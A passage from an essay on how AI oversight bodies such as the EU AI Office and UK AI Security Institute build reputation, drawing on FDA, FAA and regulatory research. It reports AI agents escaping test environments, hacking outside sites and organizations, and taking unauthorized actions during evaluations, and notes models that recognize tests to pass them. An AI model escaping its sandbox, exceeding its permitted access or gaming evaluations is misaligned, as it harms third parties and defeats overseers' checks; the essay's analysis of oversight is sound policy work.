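The reviewer in Asterisk argues that the FDA's reputation has declined while its performance has improved, and thinks the agency is far better now than in the 1970s, when its reputation was at its height. Its workforce more than doubled between 2008 and 2019, and in recent years it has reviewed drugs faster than any other regulator. It also authorized effective COVID vaccines in record time, but its reputation then suffered one of its sharpest falls. The reviewer used to work at the FDA and is likely to think well of it,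 but the speed of its reviews is a matter of record. An oversight body that decides well can still lose the public's trust if its decisions become a partisan issue.

### When to stop testing

Carpenter has a mathematical account of how a regulator with a reputation to protect makes up its mind. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, treats product approval as a problem of learning. The regulator does not know how dangerous a product is, and it watches the results of trials as they come in. The harm it has observed by time t is

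X(t) = μt + σz(t)

where μ is the product's true danger, z(t) is random noise and σ measures how strong the noise is. The longer the regulator waits, the better it can estimate μ. Waiting also has a price, because patients and companies want the product and put pressure on the agency and on politicians.

Carpenter's main assumption is that a regulator cannot undo the effect of an approval on its reputation. The FDA can recall a bad drug, but the recall does not restore the agency's reputation, because it makes it public that the approval was a mistake. The regulator should therefore wait to approve a product until its estimated danger is some way below the point where apparent benefits equal apparent risks. This margin shrinks as the regulator learns more, because there is less left to find out.

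Several predictions follow. Very quick approvals should be rare. Some products will never get approval, even if the regulator never formally rejects anything. Companies that submit many products should get faster decisions, because the regulator already knows how those companies work. This holds, up to a point, even for a company with a worse-than-average safety record.

The last prediction is a problem for a body that wants to look tough on strong firms. If the AI Office deals with OpenAI every month and with a small French developer once a year, it may reasonably settle OpenAI's cases faster. This will look like favouritism to the small developer, and the AI Office could not disprove it with the figures alone.

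An example with invented numbers shows the logic of waiting. Suppose an oversight body tests 1,000 AI models, of which 100 are dangerous. The test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones, so 20 dangerous models and 810 safe ones pass. Of the 830 models that pass, about 2.4% are dangerous.

If the body tests those 830 models again, 4 dangerous ones and 729 safe ones pass. A model that has passed twice has a 4 in 733 chance of being dangerous, or about 0.5%.

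Now suppose that the body loses 1,000 points of reputation if it approves a dangerous model, and that running a test is as bad for it as losing 10 points. It loses nothing by blocking a model that fails a test, but companies and their customers will not let it refuse a model that keeps passing. After one pass, the body would lose 24 points on average by approving the model. Testing again would lose it about 15, with 10 for the test and about 5 for the dangerous models that would pass a second time, so it should test again. After two passes, it would lose only about 5.5 points on average by approving the model, which is less than the 10 for another test, so it should approve.

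The result depends on how much a test strains the body's resources. If the body is short of staff and a second test counts as a loss of 20, the total rises to about 25 and the body should approve after one pass. An understaffed body that wants to protect its reputation will therefore approve a larger number of dangerous models than a well-staffed one, even if its staff are just as careful.

The arithmetic also assumes that the second test has an independent chance of catching what the first one missed, which is often false for AI. A model that passes because it recognizes the test and behaves well will pass again for the same reason, so the risk stays at 2.4% however often the body repeats the test. To lower the risk, the body would need a different kind of test.

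Carpenter built his model for a regulator that approves products before they are sold, which the AI Office mostly doesn't do. But the Office must still decide when to close a case or take no action on an AI model. If that AI model later causes a disaster, people will judge the decision much as they would judge an approval.

### What deadlines do to decisions

If waiting is valuable, forcing a regulator to decide sooner should lead to worse decisions. Carpenter tested this on the FDA. A 1992 law let the agency charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency had to finish most of its reviews on time. The deadline was six months for the most important drugs and twelve months for the rest, with the twelve-month deadline cut to ten in 1997. If the agency missed too many deadlines, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees.

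*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined the timing of 1,034 drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. Once the law's deadlines were in force, approvals bunched just before them. An important drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the chance had fallen almost twelvefold. There was no such peak before the law.

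They then compared drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Drugs approved just before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later getting a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. Vioxx was one of the drugs approved just before a deadline, according to *News briefs*, a medical newsletter's report on an earlier version of the study.

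FDA officials disputed the results from the start. After they found errors in the 2008 version, Carpenter corrected it and said that the agency's own records had errors too. In the new figures, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline had serious safety problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli (an FDA economist) later argued in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 article left out obvious alternative explanations and still contained errors. They also argued that, with clean data, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

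In Carpenter's data, drugs that missed the deadline were less troublesome than those approved just before it, which is evidence against the explanation that difficult drugs take longer to review and so pile up near the deadline. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) also found that regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and that these drugs go on to cause more hospitalizations and deaths. Rushing seems likely to do some harm, but the size of the effect at the FDA is in doubt because serious safety problems are rare and reclassifying a few drugs can change the result.

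Carpenter and colleagues explain why an agency that cares about its reputation would rush its decisions. Everyone can see a missed deadline immediately, and the loss of money follows quickly. The harm from a poor decision may take years to appear, and people may never trace it to the decision. An agency can therefore put its reputation for acting promptly ahead of its reputation for being right.

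For an AI testing institute, the deadline is likely to be the developer's launch date. An institute that gets a model two weeks before launch will be tempted to present two weeks of testing as a full examination. It would protect its reputation better by publishing a list of the tests it had no time to run. If one of the untested risks later causes harm, the institute can show that it never vouched for the model on that point.

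### The objection that reputation breeds caution

Miller's complaint that officials delay useful drugs because nobody blames them for it applies directly to Carpenter's model. In the invented example, the body lost nothing by blocking a safe AI model. Suppose the public loses 200 each time, because people can't use a good product. The second round of tests wrongly flags 81 of the 810 safe models that passed the first. Averaged over all 830 models, that adds about 20 to the loss from testing again, which rises from 15 to 34. The loss from approving after one pass is only 24. The public would be better off if the body approved, but a body protecting its own reputation tests again.

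The FDA's history gives the objection some support. Harvard Gazette (2008) reports that the agency approved most new drugs within a few months in the 1950s, and that approvals slowed as it added checks after thalidomide and other failures. For years afterwards, Europeans could often get new medicines before Americans could. The former employee in Asterisk gives "a qualified 'yes'" when asked whether the FDA has been too conservative.

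Public pressure can make a regulator less cautious, though. In the 1980s people with AIDS and cancer organized and demanded faster access to experimental drugs, and the FDA changed its rules. This fits Carpenter's model, in which a regulator approves a product sooner when more people press for it and they have fewer alternatives, because delay then does more damage to the regulator's reputation. So concern for reputation makes a regulator cautious mainly when the people harmed by delay don't speak up.

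In AI, the losers from delay speak up. They include some of the richest companies in the world, which can tell ministers within hours that a regulator is holding back the economy. But the harm from a badly tested model may be hard to trace to anyone. If a criminal uses an AI model to help write malicious software, investigators may never learn which model it was. An AI oversight body that just responds to pressure could therefore end up too lenient. This may change as models cause more incidents that everybody can trace, such as the hacking cases now before the AI Office.

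A body can correct for either bias by publishing counts of both kinds of mistake. Each year it could report how many models it delayed, for how long, and how many of its objections turned out to be unfounded. Few agencies would like publishing this, but a body that admits some of its delays were unnecessary will be more believable when it defends another.

### The EU AI Office's first months

The AI Office has little performative reputation yet, good or bad. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the Office gained its enforcement powers (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The FDA's drug centre had 2,395 employees in 2005. The comparison is unfair in some ways, because the FDA reviews far more products, but 36 people can't examine many advanced models in depth at the same time. Each extra test strains the Office because it takes staff away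 from another case.

The Office moved quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, describes the Office as very cooperative before August but thinks it now expects companies to have their documents ready. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which may help its small staff decide where to look.

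Its most prominent cases concern two incidents from the summer. Models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An Anthropic model gained access to three outside organizations, also during testing. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials were in talks with both companies by 31 July. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. According to Constantin, the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

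In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission has also received an incident report about OpenAI agents that took over a German website, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site*.

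On 4 December Bloomberg, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Commission's spokesperson, who would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its powers, the Office had asked many questions but had not announced a ruling against either company.

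That is not slow for a case of this size, and a hasty ruling could do more damage than a late one. But some people are already impatient. Uuk reports on an open letter in which campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers call on EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and market removal. They also want the EU to build the capacity to check companies' claims about themselves, because the Act's strictest duties rest largely on providers' own declarations.

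### Choosing the first cases

The hacking incidents make an attractive first case. They were serious, the public has heard of them, and the companies are among the strongest in the industry. A ruling against these companies would show that the Office is willing to confront any company.

They are also legally risky. The lawyers who contest the Act's reach point out that it exempts research and that both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around this by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Court of Justice rejected that argument, the Office would lose its first big case, and every provider would know that its test environment was beyond the Office's reach.

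The safest alternative would be a case the Office would almost certainly win, such as one against a provider that has not published a summary of its training material. But a string of such wins would partly reflect a choice of easy requests, as the NTSB's acceptance rate does, and people could not judge from them whether the Office can recognize a dangerous model.

The Office might do better to base its case on the models that the companies sell. Once a provider has seen a model break out of a test environment, its risk assessment for any similar model on the European market should account for that. The Office could ask whether it did, and use the incidents as evidence of what the provider knew. The companies would certainly contest this approach, but it avoids claiming that the Act governs the test itself. The Office could also bring one or two simple cases at the same time, so that its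 early record does not depend on a single judgment.

The Office should explain why it drops a case. If it closes a file on a model without explanation and the model later causes harm, people will assume that nobody examined it. A short public statement of what the staff examined and why they stopped would let outsiders judge the decision by what the Office knew at the time.

### Forecasts that people can check

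An oversight body can publish forecasts to show some of its successes that would otherwise go unseen. For example, it could estimate a 20% chance that somebody will use a model in a cyberattack that does more than €10 million of damage within a year, instead of just calling the model "high risk". Comparing many such forecasts with what happens tests the body's judgment without anyone having to prove what would have happened in any single case. If it makes 50 forecasts of 20%, about 10 of the events should happen. If 25 happen, the body is underestimating the danger, and if none do, it is exaggerating.

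A serious weakness of this method is that nobody can check a forecast if the body blocks the model or the developer fixes it, and these are the cases in which the body most wants credit. The body can partly make up for this by forecasting the risks of models it allows, since a body that judges those risks accurately is probably also right about the models it blocks. It can also forecast outcomes that don't depend on release, such as whether an independent team with access to the same model will get past its safeguards within a week.

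It would take a body many years to build a convincing record of forecasting rare disasters. Suppose it correctly gives each of 50 events a 5% chance. On average 2.5 of them will happen, but there is about a one-in-ten chance that five or more will, which would make the true risk look at least twice as high as the forecast. A new body should therefore start with more frequent events, such as successful attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and let outsiders choose some of the questions so that it can't pick only easy ones.

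Forecasts can also be used against the body that makes them. A company appealing a recall will argue that an estimated 20% chance of harm means the regulator itself expects no harm. The body will have to explain that a 20% chance of a very large harm can justify a recall, ideally when it publishes the forecast, before any case reaches court.

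## Technical reputation: knowing the subject

An oversight body's technical reputation is the belief that it has the expertise it needs. A body can have that expertise without the reputation, for instance because it keeps its best reports confidential. It can also catch every dangerous model without any expertise by calling all models dangerous, but engineers would not respect that method.

People often conflate expertise with good results, as respondents did in the European Chemicals Agency survey. But specialists can judge a body's expertise from its methods on the day it publishes them, while it takes years to find out whether its warnings come true. Technical reputation is therefore probably the quickest kind for a new body to earn. Judges, ministers and hospital managers can't assess the methods themselves and mostly rely on what specialists tell them, so a body that loses the respect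 of a few hundred engineers may soon lose everyone else's.

### How the FDA defined evidence

The FDA's three trial phases are the best-known case of technical reputation turning into conceptual power. In phase 1, researchers give a drug to a small group, usually healthy volunteers, to see whether they tolerate it. In phase 2, they look for a suitable dose and signs that the drug helps patients. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the drug, so the groups differ only by luck and the treatment, and statisticians can calculate how big a difference luck alone would produce.

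According to Asterisk, some companies were already running randomized trials before 1962, when Congress let the FDA judge whether medicines work. The agency turned ideas from academic statistics, pharmacology and medicine into requirements. Companies then needed people who understood the requirements, so they set up "regulatory affairs" departments and moved them to the centre of the business. Other countries copied the American system, and eventually nearly everyone in the field used "efficacy" to mean what the FDA meant by it.

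Genentech, then a young biotechnology company, learned this in 1982, when the FDA rejected its product. The company had not asked the agency whether the outcomes it was measuring in a trial would count as evidence.

The agency also spread lesser-known methods, such as adjusting for multiplicity. Suppose a company measures 20 unrelated outcomes of a useless drug and counts an outcome as a success if chance would produce that result only 5% of the time. The chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Adjusting for multiplicity means requiring stronger evidence for each outcome when a company measures many. An AI developer that runs 20 safety tests and publishes only the most flattering result creates the same problem.

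Companies followed the FDA's definition of evidence largely because they could not legally sell their drugs to Americans otherwise. The agency's technical standing better explains why academic scientists and foreign regulators, whom it could not command, adopted the same concepts, though the size of the American market must have helped there too. A testing institute that cannot keep any product off the market should not expect expertise alone to give it the FDA's influence over what counts as evidence.

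### What EU agencies stress under threat

Agencies also try to build technical reputation through what they publish about themselves. In *Building organizational reputation in the European regulatory state*, Rimkutė (2019) compared all 45 EU agencies and bodies. She expected agencies under heavy outside scrutiny to emphasize fair procedures and moral concern, because talk of science and results would not be enough to win over hostile audiences. She expected agencies under little scrutiny to stick to expertise and results.

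For each agency, she collected 150 to 400 pages of text from its website, annual report and plans for the coming years. Software counted keywords associated with each of Carpenter's four dimensions. To measure threat, she counted how often members of the European Parliament named each agency in written questions in 2015. Fourteen agencies had more than ten mentions, and she classed the other 31 as facing low threat. The table gives the average number of keywords per 1,000 words.

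| Dimension | High-threat agencies | Low-threat agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 17.73 | 12.55 |
| Performative | 15.24 | 15.81 |
| Procedural | 5.89 | 5.88 |
| Moral | 2.15 | 2.24 |

Only the technical difference was statistically significant, and it contradicted the prediction. Rimkutė concludes that agencies under threat fall back on the purpose governments created them for, which in the EU is mostly to supply expertise.

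A simpler explanation is the subjects these agencies work on. At least eight of the 14 high-threat agencies deal with health, safety, the environment or security, including the food, medicines and disease-control agencies. An agency that assesses pesticides will write about evidence and methods whether or not anyone is attacking it. Rimkutė found that agencies in these fields used 16.20 technical keywords per 1,000 words, against 11.37 for agencies concerned with the economy. That difference is almost as large as the gap between agencies under high and low threat. She compared the groups on one characteristic at a time, so her figures cannot separate the effect of threat from the effect of subject.

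The measure has other limits. It counts vocabulary, so a sentence admitting a scientific error could score as highly as one claiming a scientific success. A parliamentary question can be friendly. The texts also come from a single period, and Rimkutė did not follow any agency as the pressure on it rose. Most importantly, her study covers what agencies wrote, not what readers came to believe.

If threatened agencies do turn to technical language, they may be addressing the wrong complaint. A longer appendix on methods, for example, will not reassure critics who accuse an oversight body of being too close to OpenAI.

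### The Boeing 737 MAX

For decades, aviation authorities around the world deferred to the FAA, the US aviation regulator. Under international agreements, the authority in the country where an aircraft is designed certifies it, and the others mostly check that work without repeating it. They therefore relied on the FAA for Boeing's aircraft. When batteries on the Boeing 787 overheated in January 2013, the FAA grounded the aircraft and authorities elsewhere followed.

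The FAA in turn relied on Boeing. Under a scheme called Organization Designation Authorization, about 1,500 Boeing employees checked designs on the agency's behalf, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. One of these covered MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed did not find out until after the first crash.

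That crash, of a Lion Air flight in October 2018, killed 189 people. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed as well, killing 157. National authorities then acted in this order:

- On 11 March China grounded the aircraft, followed by Indonesia. The FAA told other authorities that it was airworthy.
- On 12 March Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom and the EU's aviation safety agency were among those that stopped it flying. That evening the FAA said it had found no basis for a grounding.
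- On 13 March Canada grounded it, citing satellite data on the flight path, and the United States did so a few hours later.

The authorities that acted in the first two days had no better data than the FAA, but two similar crashes in five months worried them more than the FAA's assurance comforted them. Some of this may have had little to do with the FAA's competence, since politicians everywhere were under pressure to act and China was in a trade dispute with the United States. But Britain, Australia and the EU had no such dispute, and in 2013 they had been content to let the FAA lead.

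In October 2019 a review panel with members from nine foreign authorities, the FAA and NASA reported that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. Foreign authorities then did more of their own checking. The FAA cleared a modified 737 MAX in November 2020. The European agency did its own review and test flights before clearing the aircraft in January 2021. Canada cleared it the same month and added its own requirements. China's authority accepted the changes in December 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the aircraft until 2023. The European agency's director said it would examine American designs more closely. Boeing cited changed certification requirements around the world as one reason for delays to its next large aircraft, the 777X.

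Other countries still rely on much of the FAA's work because few have the resources to repeat it, but they now check more of the riskiest parts themselves. The FAA lost their unquestioning deference because it had endorsed judgments it was not equipped to make, and the same could happen to any AI oversight body that certifies a model largely on the developer's own tests. The case also damaged the FAA's moral reputation, because many people concluded that it was too friendly with Boeing. It is hard to say how much of the foreign authorities' caution came from doubts about the FAA's knowledge rather than its independence.

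### How the UK institute built its standing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had to build a technical reputation from nothing. The government founded it in 2023, and within about two years it had studied more than 30 advanced AI systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with recruiting leading technical people into government despite paying less than private companies. They also report that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, and that ten other countries have set up similar organizations, often with British help.

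The institute gives away some of its tools, including Inspect, which other evaluators can use to test models, and optstop, which determines when a test has run long enough to give a reliable answer. Sharing the software lets outside engineers check it for mistakes and gets them used to measuring models the institute's way. The FDA did something similar on a larger scale with trial phases. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that AI safety nonprofits around the world have adopted the institute's tools.

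It also publishes results that specialists can challenge. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

In December the institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

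The institute said the results supported OpenAI's own decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold*, a model earns this rating if it can either find and exploit unknown weaknesses across many well-defended systems or carry out a complete attack on a hardened target from only a high-level instruction. A single simulated network is better evidence of the second ability than of the first. The simulation also had no security team watching it, and a setup error gave the model a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models' cyber safeguards were switched off, so the results do not show what the public can do with them.

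Another evaluator's results look less dramatic. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of the company's "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of its "Elite" ones. The two sets of results are compatible, since Irregular used different tasks, some of them on real software and hardware. But readers who saw only one set would judge the model's capabilities differently from readers who saw only the other.

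When the institute agrees with a developer that its product is dangerous, the finding is unflattering but also advertises the product's capability. A published finding that a developer had underrated a model's danger would give outsiders better evidence of the institute's independence.

The National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency, called the advance a "major step change" and told organizations to respond. An important audience thus seems to have acted on the institute's findings. However, the centre had reviewed the design of Zero Energy, so it was not an outside judge of the test.

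### Access, staff and ageing tests

Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute has no legal power to demand a model and depends on developers' goodwill to run these tests.

That goodwill stopped being enough in September 2026, when the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British institute tested them, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. By mid-October the administration had dropped its objection, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*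 (2026) then announced that the institute was evaluating the latest models after work with developers and the US government.

The institute's technical reputation did not protect it from a dispute about nationality. It may have helped end the dispute, since developers had reason to want the institute's tests back, but no public evidence shows that it did. A legal right of access would have made it harder for the companies to refuse the institute, although a British law could not easily have settled a disagreement with the US government.

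Developers also control much of the information that testers need. OpenAI says that before it released GPT-5 in 2025, its staff met the institute's about once a week and gave them versions of its systems specially configured for testing. The testers attacked the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers tried again. This cooperation almost certainly improved the tests, but it also gave the institute a reason to stay on good terms with a company it was judging. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a developer has withheld something. The institute is still in a stronger position than the FAA was with MCAS, because it runs its own experiments on the model.

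The institute also depends on the companies for staff, because it pays less than they do. It has recruited well so far, perhaps because few other employers can offer early access to every leading developer's models. But each evaluation it publishes makes its authors more attractive to those developers. If several senior people left together, outsiders would probably go on trusting the institute for a while after it had lost their expertise.

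The institute's tests also go out of date quickly. Zero Energy took five months to build, and two models beat it the first time the institute used it. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Once models succeed every time, the institute can't use the success rate to tell whether the next one is better. It can still compare time and cost, as it did with the two Astra models, but it will need harder tests. It also had only four days in November to examine GPT-6.2 Astra before release. Admitting the misjudgment in public was sensible, since specialists would have noticed it anyway.

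### Accrediting independent evaluators

A single public institute is unlikely to keep up with every developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a US federal clearinghouse that would accredit private evaluators against minimum standards and assign them to developers. Fees from participating developers would fund the work. According to the proposal, safety claims currently rest on tests run by the companies themselves or by evaluators they chose.

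It matters who chooses the evaluator, because an evaluator who needs repeat business has a reason to please the client. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Auditors assigned at random and paid from a central fund reported pollution more truthfully than auditors hired by the plants, and the plants with assigned auditors then polluted less. The researchers also rechecked some of the audits, which may explain part of the improvement, so an AI clearinghouse should probably copy the rechecking as well as the assignment and central payment.

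Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing systems in high-risk industries. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private evaluators could assess company governance and security, and run tests that only put questions to a model and study its answers, under public supervision. They estimate that a public body might need hundreds of employees in a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the United States. The EU AI Office has 36 evaluators, well short of that.

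Aviation has been described as an industry in which public bodies are heavily involved in designing audits, collecting evidence and judging it. The 737 MAX shows how much of the collecting and judging can pass to the manufacturer while the public body keeps formal responsibility. Accreditation carries a similar risk. A clearinghouse vouches for evaluators it does not watch every day, and if one of them approves a disastrous model, people will doubt all the others that hold the same certificate. To prevent this, the clearinghouse would need enough experts of its own to recognize poor work, which means competing with everyone else for scarce people. Minimum standards would also need frequent revision, or evaluators could keep their accreditation by running tests that every new model passes.

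Another weakness is that the fee is voluntary. The developers with the most to hide are the least likely to join, unless a statute, insurers or customers require an accredited evaluation.

### Sophisticated tests of the wrong thing

An oversight body can earn a good technical reputation with tests that miss the main risk. Specialists admire difficult, well-designed experiments, and it is easier to see that a test is accurate than to notice what it leaves out.

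Suppose that 100 AI models are dangerous, 60 because they are good at hacking and 40 because they ignore their instructions in ways that nobody tests for. A hacking test that catches 90% of the first group finds 54 dangerous models. Perfecting that test would raise the total to 60, while adding a crude test that catches only half of the second group would raise it to 74. Adding the crude test would protect more people, even though perfecting the hacking test would probably win the body more admiration.

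AISI's staff have recognized part of this problem. Earlier hacking tests often used puzzles from security competitions. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), a talk about the institute's move to simulated networks, explains that such puzzles were unrealistic, too simple, and poor at representing the monitoring that real defenders use. Zero Energy was far more realistic, but it still had no active defenders.

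A more serious case came in July 2026, when the institute was measuring how well AI agents could solve a security challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations on the internet. The attempts failed, and the institute found no resulting harm. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the institute had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and had not revisited that judgment quickly enough as models improved. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, and its general security monitoring caught the problem instead. The staff had carefully measured one danger but were not looking for another that the same models posed.

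The institute published the failure, changed its security and said it would ask METR, an independent evaluator, to review the incident. It also began to measure the behaviour it had missed. In September, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra took similar unauthorized actions more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

An oversight body could check for such gaps before an accident reveals them. It could ask an outside group to prepare 20 models, training 10 of them to behave dangerously in ways only that group knows. If the body's evaluators found 7 of the 10 dangerous models and wrongly flagged 1 of the 10 harmless ones, a judge or a minister could understand the result without understanding the tests. The exercise would cover only the dangers the outside group had thought of, so the body should use a different group each time.

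## Procedural reputation: fair and known rules

An oversight body with excellent tests can still lose a case and damage its procedural reputation if it never lets the company respond to the results. Judges, legislators and journalists can assess procedure without understanding AI models, so they often notice procedural mistakes more easily than technical ones.

A body with fair procedures does six things:

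- It gives notice, telling the company what it suspects before it decides.
- It gives the company a hearing, in person or in writing.
- It considers all the relevant evidence, including evidence against its own first view.
- It states its reasons.
- It treats like cases alike, so that two developers with the same fault get the same ruling.
- It lets somebody independent review the decision on appeal.

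A procedure can be lawful without looking fair. Suppose a statute gives developers ten days to answer an accusation, and a regulator sends one of them a 2,000-page file. Allowing only ten days is legal, but nobody who has seen the file will think the developer had a proper chance to respond. A regulator could also hold long, courteous hearings that satisfy everyone and then lose in court because the statute never gave it the power to issue the order. Judges care mostly about lawfulness, while companies and the public are more likely to go by what looks fair.

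### Do losers accept fair decisions?

The psychologist Tom Tyler argued in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) that people accept decisions against them more readily if they think the authority decided fairly. He interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents about the police and courts, and 804 of them again a year later. Those who felt fairly treated tended to see the authorities as more legitimate, and people who saw them as legitimate reported breaking the law less often. One explanation is that people usually can't tell whether a decision is correct, so they judge it by how the authority treated them.

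Interviews can't rule out that law-abiding people get politer treatment. A randomized trial by David Weisburd and colleagues, *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (2022), is stronger evidence. The researchers randomly assigned 120 high-crime places in three American cities to officers with intensive training in fair treatment or to officers without it. Recorded crime incidents fell by 14% in the first group relative to the second. But residents of those places did not rate the police as significantly fairer or more legitimate, so the trial supports Tyler's advice better than his explanation. The trial also measured neighbourhood crime, which is quite different from a losing party's decision to accept a ruling.

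In *Individual and Corporate Dispute Resolution* (1993), Allan Lind and colleagues studied lawsuits that American federal courts had sent to arbitration, where either side could reject the award and go to trial. Both individuals and companies were more likely to accept the award if they thought the process was fair. In *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (1996), Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite found more mixed results in Australian nursing homes. Of the aspects of fairness they measured, only managers' sense of having had a say predicted whether the homes later complied.

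These findings probably carry over only partly to the largest AI developers. A nursing home manager meets the inspector and then decides what to do. At a large developer, the engineers who met the regulator may have no say in whether to appeal, and the directors who decide will compare the cost of obeying with the chance of winning. If an order would cost the company billions, a polite hearing is unlikely to change their minds. Fair procedure should still affect them indirectly, because it gives their lawyers fewer grounds for appeal. It may have more direct influence on compliance with the small, inexpensive requests that make up most of a regulator's work.

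### Expert advisory committees

An advisory committee is a panel of outsiders that an agency consults before it decides. The FDA's committees consist mainly of medical and scientific experts, along with patient, community and industry representatives. They normally meet in public and usually vote. The FDA does not have to follow the vote. But the committees bring evidence into the open and put pressure on the agency to explain its decision, especially when it goes against the vote, so they serve a procedural purpose as well as providing expertise.

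Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined all 409 meetings of the FDA's human drug committees from 2010 to 2021. The committees voted on a regulatory question at 325 of them. The researchers excluded ties, votes that a later vote replaced and a few others they could not classify or compare, leaving 298. By November 2022 the FDA had acted in line with 262 of these (88%).

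The rate depends on how the committee voted and how long one waits. The table gives the figures for new drugs.

| Committee's vote | FDA in agreement after one year | FDA in agreement by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| For approval | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against approval | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

After one year, the FDA had followed negative votes about as often as positive ones. Agreement with negative votes then fell as the agency approved some of the drugs its committees had opposed. Half of the approvals that followed a negative vote came more than 700 days after it, by which time new evidence may have emerged. Therefore, the FDA was not always overruling its advisers, although it usually did not ask them to review the new evidence.

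Some agreement would occur by chance, since committees and the FDA both favour most drugs. By November 2022 the FDA had approved 78% of the new drugs in the comparison, and committees had supported 71%. The two agreed on 88% of the drugs, compared with about 62% if they had decided independently.

The extra agreement does not prove deference, which would require the FDA to accept a committee's judgment because the committee made it. The agency and its advisers look at the same trials and may reach the same conclusion independently. Daval and colleagues also raise the possibility that the FDA organizes committees in a way that favours the decision it already wants. A better test would be to record what the agency's reviewers thought before each meeting and see how often the vote changed their minds.

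The FDA can also choose whether to hold an advisory committee meeting. It held 50 in 2012 but only 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. An agency that consults its advisers only when it expects support will have a high rate of agreement and learn very little. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies and found that agreement with committees was the most consistent result, but this can't show who is influencing whom.

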